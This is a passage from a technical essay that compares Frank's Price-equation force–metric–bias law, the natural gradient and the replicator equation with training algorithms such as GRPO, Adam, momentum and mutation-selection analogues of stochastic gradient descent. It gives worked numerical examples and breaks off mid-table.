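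A training program does not have this problem, because its metric does not come from a population. In gradient descent, the metric M is ηI, and the engineer chooses η. The derivation explains why the update is a slope multiplied by a matrix, but it does not determine the matrix.

Frank replies that the origin of M does not matter, and that "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix". The terms of the law are sufficient statistics for the step, so anyone who knows them can calculate the change in the mean without the full list of members and frequencies. Two processes with the same M, f, b and noise therefore take the same step, whether or not either has a population.

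This is correct for the arithmetic of one step, but the two processes may still have different causes and behave differently over later steps. In a population, M is a measurable property of the members. If no member differs in some direction, selection cannot move the mean that way, however steep the slope. Frank draws the same contrast when he writes that evolution sets its own covariance matrix, while the designer of an algorithm chooses the metric.

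Selection also reduces the variation it acts on. In the first row of the table, the variances fall from 0.5 and 0.02 to 0.333 and 0.0167 in one round, whereas a learning rate of 0.1 stays the same after a gradient step. Frank notes that populations lose variation until mutation restores it, and that CMA-ES, the sampling algorithm described earlier, avoids the loss by keeping the spread of its samples artificially wide.

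The loss of variation lends some support to his description of the metric as inverse curvature. If selection continues without mutation and with the same fitness rule, the starting variances matter less and less, and each variance becomes roughly inversely proportional to the curvature in its direction. After 100 rounds the two variances are about 0.0098 and 0.00095. Their ratio is close to ten, as in Newton's metric, but by then the population has too little variation left to move far.

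### What an identity can explain

Since Frank derives Mf and b from an identity, critics of the Price equation can also object that his law explains nothing because it fits everything. The law does fit any update. For example, a program that set every weight to zero would satisfy it with b = −θ and all other terms equal to zero. Frank grants that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and, at the end of the derivation, calls it a notational partition of change.

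The economist Matthijs van Veelen has made the most detailed version of the charge, which concerns the regression that produces f. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) shows that every statistical model of biological fitness that includes a constant and a linear term has a corresponding Price-like identity. All of these identities are exact, but their coefficients are meaningful only if the underlying model is the right one for the data.

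The difficulty appears in a small population of three equally common types with weights θ of 0, 1 and 2. Their fitness is 1.5 − 0.3θ², which gives 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and the selection term is −0.4. Frank's straight line gives this value as its slope of −0.6 times the variance of θ, which is 2/3. A curve with a squared term gives the same value with a linear coefficient of 0 and a squared coefficient of −0.3, because −0.3 times the covariance of θ and θ², which is 4/3, is also −0.4. On the straight line, fitness falls by 0.6 with each extra unit of weight, but the actual fitness falls by 0.3 with the first unit and 0.9 with the second.

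This objection has less force against gradient descent, which uses the slope at one point and recalculates it after every step. Any smooth performance function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so the linear model becomes accurate as the population's spread narrows. But the covariance matrix also approaches zero, which is a problem for the selection account because that matrix supplies the metric. A population wide enough to supply a useful metric may have a misleading regression slope.

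Van Veelen also distinguishes what happened in a population from the effects of its genes. In one of his examples, the only carrier of a gene has two offspring and the only non-carrier has none. The regression coefficient is 2, but two individuals are too few to conclude that the gene raises fitness by 2. A training program can calculate a mutant's loss on the training data exactly, which removes this kind of chance, but the population still needs enough members. With two mutants of a million-weight network, selection can move the mean only along the line between them, and infinitely many lists of slopes fit their fitnesses equally well. Estimating a separate slope for every weight takes more than a million mutants. Gradient descent avoids this problem by calculating the slopes with calculus.

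*The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless. Biologists have had a similar argument about Hamilton's rule, which predicts when helping relatives will evolve from the cost to the helper, the benefit to the recipient and their relatedness. One tradition redefines cost and benefit as partial regression coefficients. The rule then always holds, but the coefficients can change as the gene for helping becomes more common. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen instead adds terms for the effects that the simple rule leaves out. We face much the same choice when describing training. We can define f and b so that the law always holds, or we can commit to a particular rule for them, which may turn out to be wrong.

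Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, is more sympathetic to the equation, and attributes some of the confusion to its combination of simplicity and generality, which has led people to misunderstand how to use it. Frank's answer in the 2025 article is also about use. Any process of change has a starting state, a rule and a final state, and people usually know two of these and work out the other. He distinguishes three uses accordingly:

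- A descriptive use takes the starting and final states and defines the rule from them. If two mutants go from equal frequencies to 0.6 and 0.4, their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8 by definition.
- An inductive use also starts from the two states, but tries to infer the hidden causes of the change. Someone who saw the same shift might infer that lower weights perform better, and could be mistaken.
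- A deductive use starts from the first state and a known rule and calculates the result. Given the losses and the strength of selection, it predicts the frequencies 0.6 and 0.4.

Critics are right that the descriptive use is empty. Deductive predictions can fail, but their content comes from the performance function and the update rule. Training is mainly a deductive case, because engineers wrote the rule and can calculate the next weights without mentioning selection. The inductive use is more helpful when the rule is known but its effects on the parts of a network are not, for instance when a researcher wants to know why one circuit grew.

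### One step does not determine the next

A model is dynamically sufficient if the quantities it tracks are enough to calculate their own future values. The Price equation is not, and the force–metric–bias law inherits the gap. Take two populations in which the fitness of each type is proportional to its weight, and no member changes. Both begin with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1:

| Weights and their frequencies | First step | Variance afterwards | Second step |
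|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5) and 3 (0.5) | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 (0.8) and 4 (0.2) | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.6 |

The two populations start with the same metric, force and bias, so their first steps are the same. The second step is twice as large in the population with the rare type of weight 4, because that type becomes more common and widens the spread. The terms of the law are sufficient for one step, as Frank says, but they do not include the shape of the distribution, which determines the metric for the next step.

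Frank (2012) replied to earlier complaints of this kind that disputes about dynamics have nothing to do with the Price equation itself. He thought the equation was mainly valuable for showing, in the abstract, what all selection processes share. That is a fair defence, but predicting a training run requires another model. Mann instead derives a version for categories such as colour, which tracks the share of every type rather than an average. Mann argues that selection changes whole distributions and that an average leaves out much of that change. Tracking the distribution recovers its shape, but predicting the next step still requires a rule for fitness.

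Some algorithms fill the gap with a rule for the metric. One of Frank's examples is the Kalman filter, which estimates the changing state of a system from noisy measurements. Its metric is the covariance of the current estimate's error, and its force is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, scaled by how informative the measurement is. The filter assumes normally distributed errors and a known model of how the system changes, so it can calculate each covariance from the one before without a list of the possible states.

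In gradient descent, the current weights, the learning rate and the loss function determine all later weights. Adam also needs its two running averages, and a stochastic run needs the order of the minibatches. The training code supplies the rule for computing each update, which the Price equation lacks.

### Grimmer's objection

Grimmer calls Frank's law a "genuine and powerful unification" but objects that it is "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use the law to label an algorithm's parts and find their evolutionary counterparts, but not to work out what fitness landscape, reproduction or mortality would make a population behave like that algorithm, or whether any population could. Adam fits Frank's classification, for example, yet Grimmer argues that its momentum term needs changing before the algorithm can count as a faithful simulation of evolution.

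Grimmer finds the gap clearest in the noise term. In population genetics, random drift has a definite source and size, whereas Frank adds ξ to complete the law, and its form depends on the algorithm. This criticism is sound, and the earlier problem of counting luck twice supports it. Grimmer instead derives the noise from mutation and from changes in the variance of each lineage.

The complaint about generating things is harder to assess because Grimmer and Frank have different aims. Grimmer wants algorithms that also serve as experiments on Darwinian evolution. Frank wants a common structure that lets one field borrow from another, and a taxonomy may be enough for that. For example, comparing metrics shows that Adam's depends on the size of past gradients, while that of Newton's method depends on curvature.

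Beyond classifying algorithms, Frank concludes that the law provides a foundation for designing new ones. He suggests that the resemblance between Kalman filters and common optimizers may lead to refinements. He also suggests extending stochastic weight averaging, a method that trains a network, continues training for a while, and averages the weights reached along the way. The extension would alternate between averaging and further training on difficult problems. The article tests neither suggestion, and all the algorithms it classifies predate the law.

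## When the natural gradient is exactly a selection process

Frank's law fits gradient steps with any metric, so a step can fit the law without being selection. For a list of frequencies, however, one metric makes gradient ascent on mean fitness identical to the replicator equation. Statisticians call it the Fisher information metric, and the natural gradient is the gradient that uses it. Shahshahani brought the same metric into population genetics in 1979, and Amari published a natural gradient method for learning in 1998. Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) explains why the Shahshahani and Fisher metrics are the same.

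### Measuring the distance between frequencies

Surace, Pfister and colleagues point out in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that the list of partial derivatives, which textbooks often define as the gradient and call the steepest direction, is steepest only for one way of measuring distance. One of their examples is the cost (x − 1)², where x is positive. At x = 2, gradient descent on x lowers x at a rate of 2. Gradient descent on √x, with the same cost, lowers x at a rate of 16. With several variables, a change of coordinates can alter the direction as well as the speed.

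To remove this ambiguity, we need a rule for the length of a small step. Geometers call this rule the metric, and the matrix M in Frank's law corresponds to its inverse. For frequencies, the Fisher metric gives a small change dqᵢ the squared length

Σ dqᵢ²/qᵢ

The same change in frequency therefore has a greater Fisher length when the type is rare. The formula is easier to picture in square-root coordinates, sᵢ = √qᵢ. The frequencies sum to one, so the squares of the sᵢ do too, and each population is a point on a sphere of radius one. Since dsᵢ = dqᵢ/(2√qᵢ), the squared Fisher length is 4Σ dsᵢ², so Fisher distance is twice the ordinary distance along the sphere.

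With two types, the sphere becomes a quarter circle, and a type with frequency p is at the angle arcsin √p. An increase from 1% to 2% covers a Fisher distance of 0.083, while an increase from 50% to 51% covers only 0.020.

Surace and colleagues cite a theorem by Chentsov that the Fisher metric is, up to an overall scale, the only one unaffected by distinctions that carry no information. Suppose a biologist labels each member of a type heads or tails by tossing a coin. A change d in the type's frequency q becomes two changes of d/2 in groups of size q/2. The squared Fisher length is still d²/q, but the ordinary squared length falls from d² to d²/2, so a meaningless label would change the steepest direction under the ordinary metric.

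### The proof

Let each type have a fixed fitness fᵢ, so that mean fitness is f̄ = Σ qᵢfᵢ. The natural gradient is the change v that gives the best trade-off between fitness gained and Fisher distance moved. It maximizes

Σ fᵢvᵢ − ½ Σ vᵢ²/qᵢ

subject to Σ vᵢ = 0, because the frequencies must still sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every vᵢ equals the same constant c:

fᵢ − vᵢ/qᵢ = c, so vᵢ = qᵢ(fᵢ − c)

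Summing over the types gives 0 = f̄ − c. The natural gradient is therefore

vᵢ = qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. The proof assumes that every frequency is positive, since the metric divides by them.

The ordinary gradient gives a different result. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe its counterpart for frequencies, in which each type's share changes at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the unweighted average fitness of all types. The table compares the two gradients for three types.

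| Fitness | Frequency | Rate under the natural gradient | Rate under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.26 | +1 |

The ordinary gradient doesn't depend on how common each type is. Following it would increase the share of a type with frequency zero if that type were fit enough, whereas under the replicator equation that type's frequency would stay at zero.

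The match also holds for finite steps, as long as they are small enough that no frequency becomes negative. A natural gradient step with learning rate η multiplies each frequency by 1 + η(fᵢ − f̄), which is the linear fitness rule from the earlier example of imagined mutants. In the Price equation, the selection term contains the whole change and the transmission term is zero.

### Variance in fitness and the need for fixed fitness

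Under the replicator equation with fixed fitnesses, mean fitness rises at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢqᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² = Var(f)

The second equality holds because the deviations qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) sum to zero. In the table, the rise is −0.35 + 0.18 + 0.78 = 0.61, which is the variance of the three fitnesses.

This is a version of what R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) shows that when a type's fitness depends on the composition of the population, mean fitness also changes because the fitnesses themselves change, and it may fall. The squared speed of the population, measured in Fisher distance, still equals the variance in fitness, so variation in fitness always changes the population but doesn't always raise its mean fitness.

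Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, and mean fitness is zero at all frequencies, so the gradient of mean fitness is zero too. Yet under the replicator equation the three frequencies cycle endlessly. Harper describes a milder case, in which the fitnesses vary but are the partial derivatives of some function of the frequencies. The replicator equation then follows the natural gradient of that function, which need not be mean fitness.

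Log loss, the usual training loss for language models, belongs to this milder case. Suppose that answer i makes up a share tᵢ of the training data and the model gives it probability qᵢ. Lowering the log loss means raising Σ tᵢ log qᵢ, whose partial derivatives are tᵢ/qᵢ. With these as fitnesses, the replicator equation becomes

dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(tᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = tᵢ − qᵢ

Under log loss, an answer has above-average fitness when the model gives it less probability than its share of the data, and this advantage disappears as its probability approaches that share. Natural gradient training on log loss therefore ends with probabilities that match the data. With fixed rewards, training eventually eliminates every answer except those with the highest reward.

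As with the Price equation, a match with the replicator equation means little if the modeller infers fitness from the observed changes. *Lie algebra structure of fitness and replicator control* (2020) proves that any smooth change in a set of positive frequencies fits the replicator equation for some choice of fitness. Here the fitness is the reward, which the engineer chose before training.

### From frequencies to parameters

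A population of weight vectors can have infinitely many types, so algorithms usually describe it with a few parameters, such as a mean and a variance. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that selection also moves these parameters along their natural gradient. The reason is that the natural gradient, unlike the ordinary one, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. For a normal distribution of one weight, with mean μ and variance V, the result is

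dμ/dt = V ∂f̄/∂μ and dV/dt = 2V² ∂f̄/∂V

With several weights, the covariance matrix takes the place of V.

If fitness is −θ²/2, mean fitness is −(μ² + V)/2. For a population with μ = 1 and V = 0.5, the mean initially falls at a rate of 0.5 and the variance at a rate of 0.25. After one unit of time, the mean is 0.667 and the variance is 0.333, the same values that one round of selection produced in the previous section. The loss of variation is therefore part of the natural gradient when the variance is one of the parameters.

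The formulas are exact throughout in this example because a normal population under quadratic fitness stays normal. With other fitness functions, they give the correct initial rates for the mean and variance, but selection soon makes the population non-normal. A model that allows only normal distributions discards this change in shape. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, imposes this restriction from the start and proves that the restricted replicator equation is the natural gradient of mean fitness.

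Otwinowski and LaMont use the equivalence to build an optimization algorithm. It gives each candidate solution a weight that grows exponentially with fitness, then combines the weighted candidates to make a new one. It adjusts the strength of selection to keep the diversity of the candidates constant, because strong selection would leave too few of them to estimate a direction. The algorithm approximates a natural gradient step without storing or inverting a matrix. On 24 test functions with five variables each, it performed about as well as CMA-ES, the sampling method described earlier, but needed more tuning. Neural networks have far more than five weights, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work for training them.

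Frank describes Amari's method as combining a local gradient with the Fisher metric of a distribution over alternative parameter vectors. That fits the normal population above. In network training, however, the distribution is usually over the network's outputs, so the population consists of possible outputs and the weights are the parameters that determine their frequencies.

### Two answers and one logit

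Suppose a network chooses between two answers, only one of which earns a reward of 1. The network has one adjustable parameter, the logit z, and chooses the rewarded answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start, p = 0.01.

The rewarded answer has a fitness of 1 and the mean fitness is p, so the replicator equation raises p at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.0099. To get the natural gradient, we need two quantities:

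- The slope of expected reward with respect to the logit is dp/dz = p(1 − p).
- The Fisher information of the logit is the average squared slope of the log probability of the sampled answer. This slope is 1 − p for the rewarded answer and −p for the other, so the average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Dividing the first by the second gives dz/dt = 1. The probability then rises at p(1 − p), in agreement with the replicator equation.

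Ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward omits the division, so dz/dt = p(1 − p). Converting from z to p multiplies this by p(1 − p) again, so p rises at p²(1 − p)² = 0.000098, about a hundred times slower than under the natural gradient. Gradient descent on log loss, with the rewarded answer as the target, gives dz/dt = 1 − p, so p rises at p(1 − p)² = 0.0098.

| Update, with a learning rate of 1 | Rate of change of p | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.99 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 |
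|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient on expected reward | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |
| Gradient descent on log loss | p(1 − p)² | 0.0098 | 0.000099 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, idealized | [p(1 − p)]^1.5 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary gradient on expected reward | p²(1 − p)² | 0.000098 | 0.000098 | 108 |

Log loss almost matches the replicator equation at low probabilities such as p = 0.01, but it is a hundred times slower at p = 0.99. A larger learning rate would not make the ordinary gradient follow the replicator equation either. Multiplying the learning rate by 101 would match the replicator equation's speed at p = 0.01, but p would then rise 25 times too fast at p = 0.5.

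GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average has no effect on selection, since adding the same amount to every fitness value leaves the replicator equation unchanged, as *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) notes. But dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning when p is close to 0 or 1.

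*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that idealized GRPO performs ordinary gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p, the Fisher distance from p = 0. GRPO therefore uses the Fisher metric to rescale its objective but still takes an ordinary gradient step in the weights, which is why it is slower than the natural gradient. The paper also finds that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the objective approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For this network the log-odds equal z, so z would rise at a constant rate and p would follow the replicator equation.

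The idealized calculation assumes very large groups. At p = 0.01, a group of eight answers contains no rewarded answer 92% of the time, and GRPO then makes no change. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives an average rate of about 0.00026 in this case. That is 2.6 times the ordinary gradient's rate but almost 40 times slower than selection.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same idealized rate for GRPO and compares the algorithm to natural selection. Its analysis also shows that the comparison has a limit, because GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever correct answer was most probable at the start, much as gradient ascent favoured the more common policy in the mixture that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed.

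Rad and colleagues also consider a faulty grader. Learning then depends on J, the grader's rate of accepting correct answers minus its rate of accepting wrong ones. They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the idea that an answer's measured reward determines whether it becomes more common, but the replicator equation and ordinary gradient ascent both predict these directions of change. Telling them apart would require measuring how the speed of learning depends on p.

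### Momentum

Many optimizers use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. Frank classifies momentum as bias. Harper and Safyan add it to the replicator equation and interpret it as a memory that one generation passes to the next. When the steps are very small, the population follows the same path as it would without momentum but moves 1/(1 − β) times faster. With β = 0.9, the probability in the two-answer example would rise at a rate of 0.099 instead of 0.0099 once the momentum had built up.

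With larger steps, momentum can change the outcome as well as the speed. In one of Harper and Safyan's simulations, a population that normally settled at a stable mixture did not settle with β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.01, but did when the step size was reduced to 0.001. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary momentum made the cycles spiral outwards until the population approached the edge, where types disappear. Nesterov momentum, a variant that calculates fitness at a point slightly ahead, made them spiral inwards. Neither happens under selection alone, so the equivalence with momentum holds only for small steps.

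### Prompts that share weights

A real network answers many prompts, and the possible answers to each prompt form a separate population. Harper shows that the metrics of separate populations add, with each population following its own replicator equation. The equivalence would therefore still hold if every prompt had its own logits. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it usually cannot make the changes that all the replicator equations require at once.

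Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and two equally common prompts. Raising θ raises the logit of the rewarded answer to prompt A and lowers the logit of the rewarded answer to prompt B by the same amount. The rewarded answers have probabilities of 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. Under the replicator equation, both logits would rise at a rate of 1, which is impossible here. The natural gradient instead gives the closest change that the network can make, measured in Fisher distance:

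dθ/dt = (0.0099 − 0.25)/(0.0099 + 0.25) = −0.92

The calculation weights each prompt by its p(1 − p), so B counts about 25 times as much as A. The rewarded answer to B gains probability at a rate of 0.23, but the rewarded answer to A loses probability at a rate of 0.009, even though it is the fittest answer to that prompt. The update projects the replicator step onto the changes the network can express, which can reverse the direction of selection for an individual prompt.

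The choice of objective matters more when prompts share weights. Davis and Recht note that with a single prompt, maximizing p, log p or any other increasing function of p gives the same optimum, but that with several prompts the effects of the choice are hard to predict. In the example, ordinary gradient ascent on the two probabilities lowers θ, while gradient ascent on their logarithms raises it. Gradient ascent on the log-odds, which matched the replicator equation exactly for one prompt, leaves θ unchanged because the two prompts' gradients are equal and opposite.

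### Approximating the Fisher matrix

Even the projected step takes too much computation and memory to calculate exactly for a large network. The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. With a million weights, it has about 500 billion distinct entries, or two terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, and the matrix changes as the network learns.

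*The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* classifies Adam's metric as diagonal, so it avoids this difficulty by needing only one number per weight. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. In the two-answer example, the two cancel if the gradients are exact and change slowly. The logit then rises at a constant rate, and p follows the replicator equation, as it does under the natural gradient.

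Adam no longer matches the replicator equation when the gradient is estimated from samples. If the program estimates the gradient of expected reward from one answer at a time, the estimate is 1 − p when it samples the rewarded answer and zero otherwise. At p = 0.01, the average gradient is 0.0099 and its root mean square is 0.099. Adam divides the first by the second, so the logit rises at a tenth of the natural gradient's rate, and p rises at 0.00099. Larger batches reduce the noise and bring Adam closer to the replicator equation.

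A diagonal metric also ignores interactions between weights. If the logit is the sum of two weights, Adam with exact gradients moves each at the full rate, so p rises at 0.0198, twice the replicator rate. The natural gradient still raises p at 0.0099, because its metric measures the change in output probabilities regardless of how many weights produce it.

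## How closely stochastic gradient descent matches mutation and selection

The match between the replicator equation and the natural gradient leaves out the randomness in evolution and training, because the replicator equation has no mutation and the natural gradient has no noise. To include this randomness, several authors have compared stochastic gradient descent with mutation and selection acting together, and proved that the two agree on average when mutations are small. But the agreement depends on how the population evolves, and the noise in these proofs differs from the noise in ordinary training.

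### Reweighting a cloud or moving it

Imagine a large cloud of weight vectors with density ρ(θ). If fitness is −L, the replicator–mutator equation for the cloud is

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(L̄ − L) + D∇²ρ

where L̄ is the average loss.

Gradient descent with equally strong noise in every direction follows a different equation, which physicists call Langevin dynamics. Each member moves down its own slope while noise pushes it about at random. The density then changes at the rate

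∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L) + D∇²ρ

The replicator–mutator equation and the equation for Langevin dynamics both contain the spreading term D∇²ρ. In the replicator–mutator equation, the loss changes how many members there are at each point without moving any of them, so its effect would be selection in the Price equation. Under Langevin dynamics, the loss moves every member and none of them multiplies, so its effect would be transmission.

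We can compare the two exactly for a single weight with loss L = kθ²/2, where k is the curvature. If the cloud starts as a normal distribution, it stays normal under both equations, so its mean θ̄ and variance V describe it completely. The replicator–mutator column below is a special case of Pathiraja and Wacker's equations for the mean and covariance.

| | Replicator–mutator | Langevin |
|---|---|---|
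| Rate of change of the mean | −kVθ̄ | −kθ̄ |
| Rate of change of the variance | 2D − kV² | 2D − 2kV |
| Final variance | √(2D/k) | D/k |
| Final variance with D = 0.005, k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Final variance with D = 0.005, k = 10 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |

With k = 1 and the same noise, the replicator–mutator cloud ends up with twenty times the variance of the Langevin cloud, because selection only thins out the members at the edges, while Langevin dynamics pulls each of them back toward the center.

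The means also move differently. Under the replicator–mutator equation, the metric is the variance, which settles at a value proportional to 1/√k, where k is the curvature. This is halfway between gradient descent, whose metric does not depend on curvature, and Newton's method, whose metric is proportional to 1/k. If the curvature is ten times greater, the mean approaches the optimum ten times faster under gradient descent, about 3.2 times faster under mutation and selection, and at the same speed under Newton's method. Stronger selection would make the mean move faster under mutation and selection but would not change this ratio.

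A population that starts at a single point has no variance, so its mean does not move at first. Starting at θ = 1 with k = 1 and D = 0.005, the replicator–mutator mean is 0.995 after one unit of time and 0.65 after ten. The Langevin mean is 0.37 after one unit and practically zero after ten.

### Narrow and flat valleys

The two equations can also lead to different solutions. Suppose the loss has two valleys that are far apart, a narrow one with a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a flat one with a minimum loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1.

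In a population at its final variance, mutation keeps pushing members up the sides of the valley, which adds √(Dk/2) to the average loss. With D = 0.005, the average loss is 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.15 in the flat one. The flat valley's population therefore grows faster, even though the best possible network is in the narrow valley. If the two populations start out the same size, the one in the flat valley is about 33 times larger after ten units of time. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. Grimmer cites a 2001 study by Wilke and colleagues that observed it in digital organisms with high mutation rates. The effect depends on the mutation rate in this example too, and the narrow valley's population grows faster if D is below about 0.00025.

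Under Langevin dynamics, the density eventually becomes proportional to e^(−L/D), and the narrow valley then holds about 50 million times as much of the cloud as the flat valley. Flatness still helps because a wider valley has more room. If both minima had the same loss, the flat valley would hold ten times as much as the narrow one. Each additional weight with these curvatures multiplies this advantage by ten, so with nine weights the flat valley would hold about twice as much as the narrow one despite its higher minimum. Langevin dynamics and a mutating population can therefore both favor flat valleys, so a preference for them does not show that a training process resembles a mutating population.

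The time needed to shift from one valley to the other also differs. A Langevin cloud can shift only if members climb over the barrier between the valleys, and the rate of crossing falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by D. In a population, one valley's share of the members can grow without any of them crossing.

### One parent and two offspring

Large mutating populations behave very differently from noisy gradient descent. The proofs that mutation and selection are equivalent to noisy gradient descent apply to much smaller populations, or to populations that hardly vary. In the simplest case, a parent at θ has two offspring, and only one survives to become the next parent.

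1. The offspring are at θ + ε₁ and θ + ε₂. The mutations are random, with variance μ² in each weight, and no direction is more likely than another.
2. Selection favours the offspring with the better performance U. Suppose the first one survives with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(U₁ − U₂))), where β is the strength of selection.
3. If the mutations are small, the difference in performance is about g·(ε₁ − ε₂), where g is the gradient of U. The probability is then about ½ + (β/4) g·(ε₁ − ε₂).
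4. Averaging over all possible mutations, the survivor is at θ + (βμ²/2)g.

The average step is a gradient step with learning rate βμ²/2. If the selection rule is smooth and favours the better offspring, its exact form changes only the learning rate. If mutations are larger in some directions than in others, their covariance matrix becomes the metric. The proof assumes that the fitness function is fixed, that the weights vary continuously, and that offspring do not combine genes from two parents.

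This result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only the average step. Any single step also has random noise with variance μ² in every weight. Step 3 requires βμ|g| to be small, but even if it were 1, the noise in a network with a million weights would be about 2,000 times as long as the average step. The process can reasonably be called a noisy gradient method, but "stochastic gradient descent" usually means the algorithm with minibatches. A proof about the average direction does not show that the two methods have the same step sizes or noise.

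### Accepting and rejecting mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derive the noise as well as the average. They change all the weights of a single network at random. If the loss falls, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔL, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise return to the old weights.

For small mutations, the average step is again −(βμ²/2)∇L, with noise of variance μ² in each weight. The factor of a half arises because the program accepts every downhill mutation, so the acceptance probability depends on the slope only for uphill mutations, which make up half of the total.

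The process follows Langevin dynamics, not the replicator–mutator equation. Its long-run density is proportional to e^(−βL), as for a Langevin cloud with D = 1/β. Because the process keeps only one network at a time, variation cannot build up over generations as it does in a large population. The metric therefore depends on the size of the mutations, not on the curvature of the loss.

If β is infinite, the network accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss. Whitelam and colleagues show that the average step has length μ/√(2π), however steep the slope. They call this clipped gradient descent, but normalized gradient descent would be a better name, since clipping usually shortens only the steps that exceed a limit.

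They tested the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. With infinite β and mutations of about 0.0000025 per weight, the average of 1,000 runs of a 90-weight network closely followed gradient descent, although the largest weights differed somewhat. A deeper network with 7,489 weights gave a similar result over 100 runs. With β = 1,000, individual runs differed greatly from gradient descent, but their average was still close to it. Larger mutations weakened the match in all the networks.

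The average over runs follows gradient descent exactly only if the average slope across the runs equals the slope at their average position. This is true for quadratic losses but not in general. For the loss θ⁴/4, for example, runs with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 have an average slope of 1.3, while the slope at 1 is 1. The agreement in the experiments therefore depends on the runs staying close together and each mutation being small.

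### One mutation spreading at a time

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start with the Gillespie–Orr mutational landscapes model from population genetics. It describes a population that is already well adapted when its environment changes. Selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each new mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises. A single point can therefore represent the population, jumping from one weight vector to another.

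The corresponding algorithm tests random mutations of the weights and adopts the best one. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that the adopted mutation approaches the gradient step as the number of tested mutations goes to infinity, provided that the steps are short, the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero. A short step improves performance in proportion to its component along the gradient, so among mutations of equal length, the best is the one closest in direction to the gradient.

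Reaching this limit takes an enormous number of mutants. The paper gives a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is 25% with two weights, 0.7% with ten and about one in 10¹⁶ with a hundred. In a network with a million weights, the best of a thousand random mutants would move along the gradient by about 0.3% of the length of its step. The algorithm could still make progress, but most of each step would be in irrelevant directions.

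Kucharavy and colleagues also apply the biological model to the flat minima hypothesis, which holds that minibatch noise drives training out of narrow minima and that networks in flat minima perform better on new data. They suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy, where several parts of a network recognize the same feature.

Suppose one network outputs a single weight and another outputs the average of ten weights. Let k be the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. Random changes of variance v in each weight raise the loss by an average of kv/2 in the first network but only kv/20 in the second, because the changes partly cancel out. The second network is therefore in a flatter valley, but it doesn't generalize any better, because the two networks had the same output on all data before the changes.

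This work links flat minima to survival of the flattest less directly than Grimmer suggests. Survival of the flattest depends on frequent mutations, which keep part of the population on the sides of the valley, whereas the Gillespie–Orr model assumes that mutations are rare.

### Following one lineage through a large population

Grimmer's construction, Darwinian Lineage Simulations, starts with a large population of many coexisting variants. Because selection and mutation act on each part of the population separately, Grimmer can divide it into lineages and later reassemble them, weighted by fitness. The construction then follows one narrow, normally distributed lineage.

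If log fitness is −L, selection moves a lineage's mean by −V∇L, where V is the lineage's covariance matrix. V is therefore the metric, as in Frank's derivation, and if the variance is the same in every direction, that variance is the learning rate. Mutation with variance μ² in each direction increases V to V + μ²I. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so selection cannot move its mean in the first generation. The learning rate is μ² in the second generation and 2μ² in the third, and it keeps growing until the lineage is too wide for −V∇L to be a good approximation.

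Grimmer keeps the lineage narrow by following only a randomly chosen part of it. Suppose a lineage has one weight with variance 0.04, and mutation raises this to 0.05. A normal distribution with variance 0.05 is a mixture of many normal distributions with variance 0.04, whose means have variance 0.01. Picking one at random returns the lineage's variance to 0.04 but shifts its mean by a random amount with variance 0.01. This shift is the genetic drift in Grimmer's model.

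In general, if V′ is the covariance in the next generation, the drift has covariance

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

Grimmer calls this the noise relation. In the example, with V = 0.04 and μ² = 0.01, it gives the following results:

| Next variance V′ | Change in learning rate | Variance of the drift W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Falls | 0.02 |
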